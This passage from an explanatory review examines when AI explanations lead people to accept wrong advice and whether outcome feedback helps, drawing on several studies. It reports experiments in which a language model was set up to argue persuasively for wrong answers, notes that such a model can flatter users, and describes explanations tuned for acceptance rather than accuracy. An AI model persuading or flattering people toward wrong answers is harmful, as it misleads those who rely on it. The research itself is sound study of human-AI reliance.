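- The person misreads the explanation or overlooks a flaw in it.
- The person reads it correctly but treats it as stronger evidence than it is, for example by concluding that the AI is 95% likely to be right when the true figure is 76%.
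- The person realises that the AI is probably wrong but follows it anyway, perhaps from fatigue.

The third is closest to what people usually mean by a bias towards explained advice. Acceptance rates alone cannot separate it from the others.

This argument does not undermine the finding that explanations raise acceptance. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that an AI changed people's decisions, even if the participants knew too little for researchers to judge those decisions. Their standard is easier to meet in some tasks than in others. A person can see that a line in a maze crosses a wall without knowing how often the AI is wrong, but someone predicting whether a borrower will default cannot check the AI's advice this way.

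Participants may bring their own knowledge to an experiment. A frequent traveller, for example, already has some idea of how often flights are late. But Hullman and colleagues argue that the experiment then partly tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the cases the researchers chose.

### Error rates that people do not expect

Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often told participants how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. The difference can be large when experimenters deliberately include extra AI mistakes.

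Schemmer and colleagues, for example, chose hotel reviews on which their 86% accurate program was right only half the time. Suppose someone expects the program to be right 86% of the time, and explanations again look plausible for 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. This person would calculate that plausibly explained advice is right 89% of the time, but on these reviews it would be right only 57% of the time. If the person is 72% accurate alone, following such advice would lower their accuracy to about 62%, even though they reasoned correctly from what they believed.

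The researcher would see heavy overreliance, but the cause would be a false belief about the AI's accuracy. Experience with the AI might correct that belief if people learned the right answers. In ordinary use, where the AI was right 86% of the time, the same habit of accepting its advice would make the person more accurate. The habit still isn't safe everywhere, because an AI can also be less accurate in use than in tests.

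### Why reasons from people can be a good sign

Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms, which the researchers call epistemic vigilance, for deciding whether to believe one another. Some assess the source, for example whether a speaker is competent and honest. Others assess the content, mainly whether it fits with what the listener already believes.

In one of their examples, Andy says that Steve does not seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to doubt her if she just says so, so she replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself or may believe her about them, and he can then judge whether they suggest a girlfriend. Barbara's reason makes her claim easier for him to check.

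Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, calls openly showing how a claim fits the facts a kind of "honest display". It carries a risk that a bare assertion avoids, because liars find it hard to keep a false story consistent with everything their listeners know. A listener can even learn from a known liar who gives a clear mathematical proof. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, add that few statements can be shown to be honest just by being spoken, as "I am not mute" can. Arguments give people another way to convince listeners who will not simply take their word.

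If advisers know that listeners might check their reasons, those with poor reasons have a motive to keep quiet. It would then be reasonable for listeners to give more weight to advice that comes with reasons, even if they check only some of them.

But Sperber also explains that the display can fail because thorough checking takes time. An argument only has to survive the checking its audience is likely to do, which leaves room for sophistry, or arguments that sound valid but are not.

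The explanation can also influence what people check it against. Sperber and colleagues suggest that listeners test a claim against the few beliefs that come to mind as they interpret it, and that a speaker can bring up other beliefs that support it. If an explanation of a used car's price mentions only the mileage, the buyer may check the mileage, find it correct and check nothing else.

### When reasons cost almost nothing

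A language model can write two fluent sentences in favour of almost any answer. According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024), this could matter because people use visible actions to prove things about their minds. A detailed apology, for example, is harder to write for somebody who doesn't understand the harm or care enough to think about it, so writing one shows understanding and care. If everyone can get such an apology from a chatbot, it no longer shows that the sender understands or cares.

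Wojtowicz and DeDeo write about people who use AI to communicate, but their reasoning plausibly extends to the reasons an AI gives. They stress that an action works as a signal only if it takes some people more effort than others. If AI halves the effort for everybody, some difference remains and the action still reveals something, but the signal is lost if AI makes the action equally easy for everybody. For an AI adviser, the relevant comparison is between the effort of defending a right answer and that of defending a wrong one. When both take the same prompt and a second of computing time, the mere fact that the AI gave a reason is hardly evidence that its answer is right.

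The threat of being caught is also weaker for a language model, which has no career to protect, although the company that sells it may lose customers if its explanations are often false. If the company selects explanations by how often people accept them, explanations for right and wrong answers may become equally persuasive, and so no longer help people tell the two apart.

The content of a reason can be good evidence even if the reason took little effort to write. No amount of computing power will produce a valid proof of a false theorem or a legal path through a solid wall. Easily produced reasons are therefore a problem mainly when readers cannot or do not check them.

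In the maze experiments, a flawless path was excellent evidence that the AI's answer was right. In Bansal and colleagues' law school experiment, a polished argument was no guide to the right answer. People who had learned elsewhere that good arguments tend to support right answers were relying on a rule that the researchers had made useless. Their mistakes show that polished arguments can mislead people, but not that the rule is unreasonable in general.

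### Data that would separate the two views

To tell bias from reasonable inference, researchers would have to measure how often explanations look plausible for right and for wrong advice. They could ask people who know about as much as the participants to rate the explanations without being told which advice was correct. Specialists would be a poor substitute because they might reject explanations that most participants would find convincing. The researchers would also need to know how accurate participants are without help, separately for cases with plausible and implausible explanations.

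Studies could help answer this by asking participants how likely they think the AI is to be right, before and after they read the explanation. Hullman and colleagues recommend paying for these answers with a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. In the Bayesian example, a plausible explanation should raise the estimate from 70% to 76%, so a participant who went up to 90% would be overreacting, even though they would accept the advice at either estimate.

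A stronger test would vary how informative the explanations are. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and its explanations look plausible for 80% of its right answers. Researchers could randomly assign people to versions of the AI that differ in how often the explanations for wrong answers look plausible, and first show them enough solved examples to learn that rate. The best responses below are for a person who is right 72% of the time without the AI.

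| Wrong answers with a plausible explanation | Chance that plausibly explained advice is right | Best response to such advice | Accuracy with that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | Accept | 83.4% |
| 60% | 76% | Accept | 74.7% |
| 80% | 70% | Keep own answer | 72.0% |

If people treat explanations as evidence, they should accept plausibly explained advice most often in the first version and least often in the last. If they are biased, explanations should raise acceptance by about the same amount in all three. Bias would be clearest in someone who understood from the examples that plausible explanations did not help identify the right answer, but still accepted more advice with them than without. Many people may adjust in the right direction but not far enough.

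Researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that participants are sensibly saving effort. In the last version, copying the AI lowers accuracy by only two points, and some participants might accept that loss to finish sooner. Using a less accurate AI or paying more for correct answers would give them a stronger reason not to copy. Comparing the same AI with and without explanations would then show whether the explanations were causing the mistake.

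## Whether outcome feedback reduces the effect

People who accept a wrong answer because its explanation was convincing might be more careful next time if they found out about the mistake. Few experiments on AI advice provide outcome feedback, which means telling people the correct answer after each decision.

### What people could learn

Feedback could teach people how often the AI is right, how often they are right without it, and whether its explanations look different when it is wrong.

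The AI's overall accuracy is the easiest of these to learn. Someone who sees an AI get 42 of 50 cases right can estimate its accuracy at about 84%, with a standard error of five percentage points. To learn their own accuracy, people have to answer before they see the advice, because otherwise they never find out what they would have said alone.

A person who knows both figures knows whether to defer to the AI in general, but not which recommendations to reject. Explanations can help with that only if the person learns how explanations for wrong recommendations differ from those for right ones.

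People learn that difference slowly because an accurate AI makes few mistakes. An AI with 84% accuracy makes only eight in 50 cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that its explanations look plausible for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The gap is 20 percentage points, but an estimate of it from 50 cases has a standard error of 18 points. About one person in ten would see plausible explanations for at least seven of the eight mistakes, and could reasonably conclude that plausibility doesn't indicate whether the AI is right. Even someone who remembered every explanation would need about 170 cases for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

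People may also give the mistakes too little weight. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a robust finding that people who learn about a choice from experience act as if rare events were rarer than they are.

People learn from feedback much faster when the AI's mistakes are common and come with a clear warning. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately received feedback. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

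Over 50 rounds with ordinary confidence scores, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants believed fell from 48% in the first ten rounds to 18% in the last ten, while the share of right answers they believed rose from 72% to 90%. They had learned to tell good advice from bad, not just to be more suspicious. But this AI was wrong half the time, so they saw about 25 mistakes. The score was also informative enough that someone who knew how to read it could have been right 97% of the time. With the explanations in the example above, someone judging an AI that was wrong equally often by plausibility alone would be right only 60% of the time.

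In another version, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of people who saw this version as non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions. People who expect good arguments to support right answers might be similarly slow to notice when an AI's best arguments support wrong ones.

### Studies with and without feedback

The most hopeful evidence comes from a comparison between studies. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Julian Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 studies in the first meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten had conditions with outcome feedback.

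Berger and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, the standardised effect size described earlier, slightly corrected for small samples. Here it compares people with AI against the better of the person alone and the AI alone, so a positive *g* means that people with AI beat both. If scores vary as much as they did in the used-car experiment, a *g* of 0.3 is about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

| Conditions | Feedback | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% interval |
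|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All | Yes | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations | No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations | Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Teams with explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than their better member. With feedback they seem to have done better, although the interval includes zero. The estimated difference between teams with and without feedback is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

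The 24 effect sizes provide less evidence than 24 separate studies would. Each compares a team with its better member, and a study with several tasks or kinds of explanation contributes several effect sizes. Only four of the ten studies with feedback included explanations.

One of the four is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 11 groups across three tasks saw explanations. All 11 did better than both the AI alone and unaided people, so they may account for much of the positive estimate. But people who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well, so the explanations were not the reason. People and the AI may have done better together because the researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to that of people, which left many mistakes by each that the other could correct.

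None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may also differ from the rest in their tasks, participants or AI. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, adding a different characteristic of the studies each time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. That is reassuring, but characteristics that nobody recorded, or several acting together, could still explain the result. Berger and colleagues say that only experiments that vary feedback can establish the cause.

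Even if feedback improves joint accuracy, people may accept as much wrong advice as before. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies with data on individual trials and found that people learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Someone who defers more to a better AI becomes more accurate, but can also accept more of its mistakes.

### An experiment that varied both

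Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, assigned feedback at random. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 and 711 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including how the two had rated each other, and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw the same couples again with an AI's prediction and could revise their estimates. The first two couples were for practice, and the other ten counted.

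Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. After each revised estimate, half of each group learned whether the couple had matched.

Feedback raised the weight people gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, which was sensible because the AI was usually more accurate than they were. The charts raised that weight by between 0.09 and 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant.

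There was no sign that the charts had less influence on people who received feedback, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. In one comparison, the interval runs from a reduction of 0.39 standard deviations to an increase of 0.08, so feedback could have cancelled the small effect of the charts.

Feedback improved accuracy significantly in the first experiment but not in the second, and the charts did not improve it in either. Ahn and colleagues think the gain from feedback was modest because people reacted more extremely. With feedback, the share of estimates that went beyond the AI's own prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Going beyond the prediction could still help, since the benefit of the advice kept growing until people had moved about twice as far as the AI suggested.

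The reaction to bad advice is more relevant to overreliance. When people had moved towards the AI's prediction and then learned that their first estimate was better, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple and made larger errors. Without feedback, their trust did not fall this way. The next couple was unrelated to the last, and the AI was still usually right, so people who had just been misled often rejected good advice.

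### Acceptance from one case to the next

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tracked case by case whether students accepted wrong advice when an AI argued for it. Students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, the 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Depending on the group, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

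The figures below show how often students adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

| Model's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

Students thus accepted wrong advice less often as they saw more mistakes. But in the fifth conversation, which was about a question they had been unsure of, students whose model had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still adopted its answer 61% of the time, although on average they rated it as often incorrect.

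In a second experiment with 128 students and no feedback, acceptance did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. On the last question, students followed the model 90% of the time if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found no overall learning about AI recommendations in an experiment without explicit feedback.

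The third experiment is the most informative about explanations, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned both feedback and argument. Some of the 420 students had a conversation, and others saw only a sentence stating the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, the model always argued against a correct answer that students had given with an average confidence of 95%.

| Feedback | Model's first four answers | Accepted a bare wrong answer | Accepted a wrong answer after a conversation | Difference |
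|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All wrong | 6% | 21% | 15 points |
| Yes | All right | 25% | 67% | 42 points |
| No | All wrong | 16% | 48% | 32 points |
| No | All right | 19% | 38% | 19 points |

Students who received feedback accepted the model's wrong argument much less often than students without feedback when the model's record was bad, but much more often when its record was good (67% of the time compared with 38%). With a good record, students had learned from the feedback that the model was reliable, and its wrong argument then persuaded them to give up a correct answer.

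The last column suggests that feedback also reduced the extra influence of argument when the model had a bad record and increased it when the record was good. This is tentative, since Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between conversations and bare answers in how much feedback and the model's record mattered. A conversation also involves more than an explanation, because people can ask questions and the model can flatter them.

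In ordinary use, an AI is much more likely to build a good record than to make four straight mistakes. An AI with 84% accuracy gets four cases in a row right about half the time, so people who receive feedback on it will often have good reason to trust it just before it makes a mistake.

There is little sign that feedback helps by teaching people to recognise bad arguments. In the first experiment, students adopted the model's answer on the last question 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, people adopted a language model's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong (p = 0.06). The model's record made a larger difference. People adopted its answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 55% if it had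 been right in two.

These results suggest that people who see errors mostly lower their trust in the AI as a whole, so they accept less of its wrong advice but also reject more of its right advice. Five conversations may be too few to learn anything subtler, as the calculation with eight errors implies. But Srinivasan and Thomason also told participants the answer after every case, over longer sequences, and giving reasons to doubt the AI still improved the decisions of people who trusted it highly.

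### Why immediate feedback did not prevent overreliance

Outcome feedback did not eliminate the effect in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants learned whether they were right after every item, and the screen for reviews also displayed their accuracy so far. On two of the three tasks, explanations still made them less accurate when the AI was wrong.

On the law school questions, participants could learn little about the explanations from feedback. The researchers had matched the explanations in style, so even a participant who studied all seven mistakes would have found no reliable warning sign in the writing.

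On the beer reviews, the confidence score was more useful to learn about than the highlights. The AI's error rate was 24 percentage points higher on the half of the reviews where it was less confident. That gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so an attentive participant could have noticed it by the end. But participants without explanations saw the same scores and could have noticed it too.

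Bansal and colleagues found that immediate feedback did not eliminate overreliance within 50 reviews or 20 questions, but may have reduced it. They averaged each person's results over all the items, so overreliance could have been greatest early on and faded later. Everyone also received feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much overreliance there would have been without it.

Feedback may have worked for the book reviews, because the AI's mistakes there were apparently obvious to most people. If so, feedback is most useful for the mistakes people are best at catching without it.

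### When the outcome is late or missing

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) explain in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* when people learn well from experience. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people learn in situations that match those where they will use what they learned. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. They retell the story of a New York doctor in the early 20th century who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor's hands were spreading the disease.

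Most experiments with feedback are kind in the sense that participants learn the truth at once. Jones and colleagues list several reasons why people who take advice from AI outside the laboratory often do not:

- The outcome may come too late, as with advice about diet, careers or investments.
- It may have many causes. A rejected job application does not show that the AI's advice on it was bad.
- It may never come, as with many historical, political or personal questions.

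Partial feedback can hide mistakes. Hogarth and colleagues describe a manager who hires only people with high test scores and so never sees how the others would have performed. Suppose a panel follows an AI's advice on 100 start-ups. It rejects 70, of which 10 would have succeeded, and funds 30, of which 10 fail. The AI has made 20 mistakes, but the panel sees only the 10 failures and never learns about the good companies it turned away. In the start-up competition described earlier, the mistakes that written rationales seemed to make people accept were mistaken rejections like these.

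Decisions can also change the outcomes that people learn from. If the manager gives new employees excellent mentors, the employees may do well even though the test was a poor guide. An AI that recommended them, and the reasons it gave, would then seem better than they were.

Without feedback, people look for other signs of accuracy. Ahn and colleagues cite research by Lu and Yin in which people judged a model's reliability by how often they agreed with it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that such shortcuts can lead people to rely on an AI too much or too little. Explanations could make agreement a less dependable sign, because someone persuaded by an explanation may count their agreement as further evidence that the AI is reliable.

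People can also cut off their own feedback. Hogarth and colleagues discuss the "hot stove" effect, in which someone avoids an option after a bad experience and so never discovers that it is usually good. A doctor who stops consulting an AI after one serious mistake will not see the cases where its advice would have been right.

One remedy is to create a kind environment. Hogarth and colleagues report that people made quite accurate judgements about difficult probability problems after experiencing simulated outcomes one at a time. An employer could similarly train staff on old cases with known answers, including extra cases where the AI was wrong so that staff see more than eight mistakes in 50. If half the cases were mistakes, the standard error in the earlier example would fall from 18 points to 13, which is still large compared with a gap of 20. The employer would also have to tell staff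 how often the AI is wrong in real use. Otherwise, staff would expect far too many mistakes and reject good advice.
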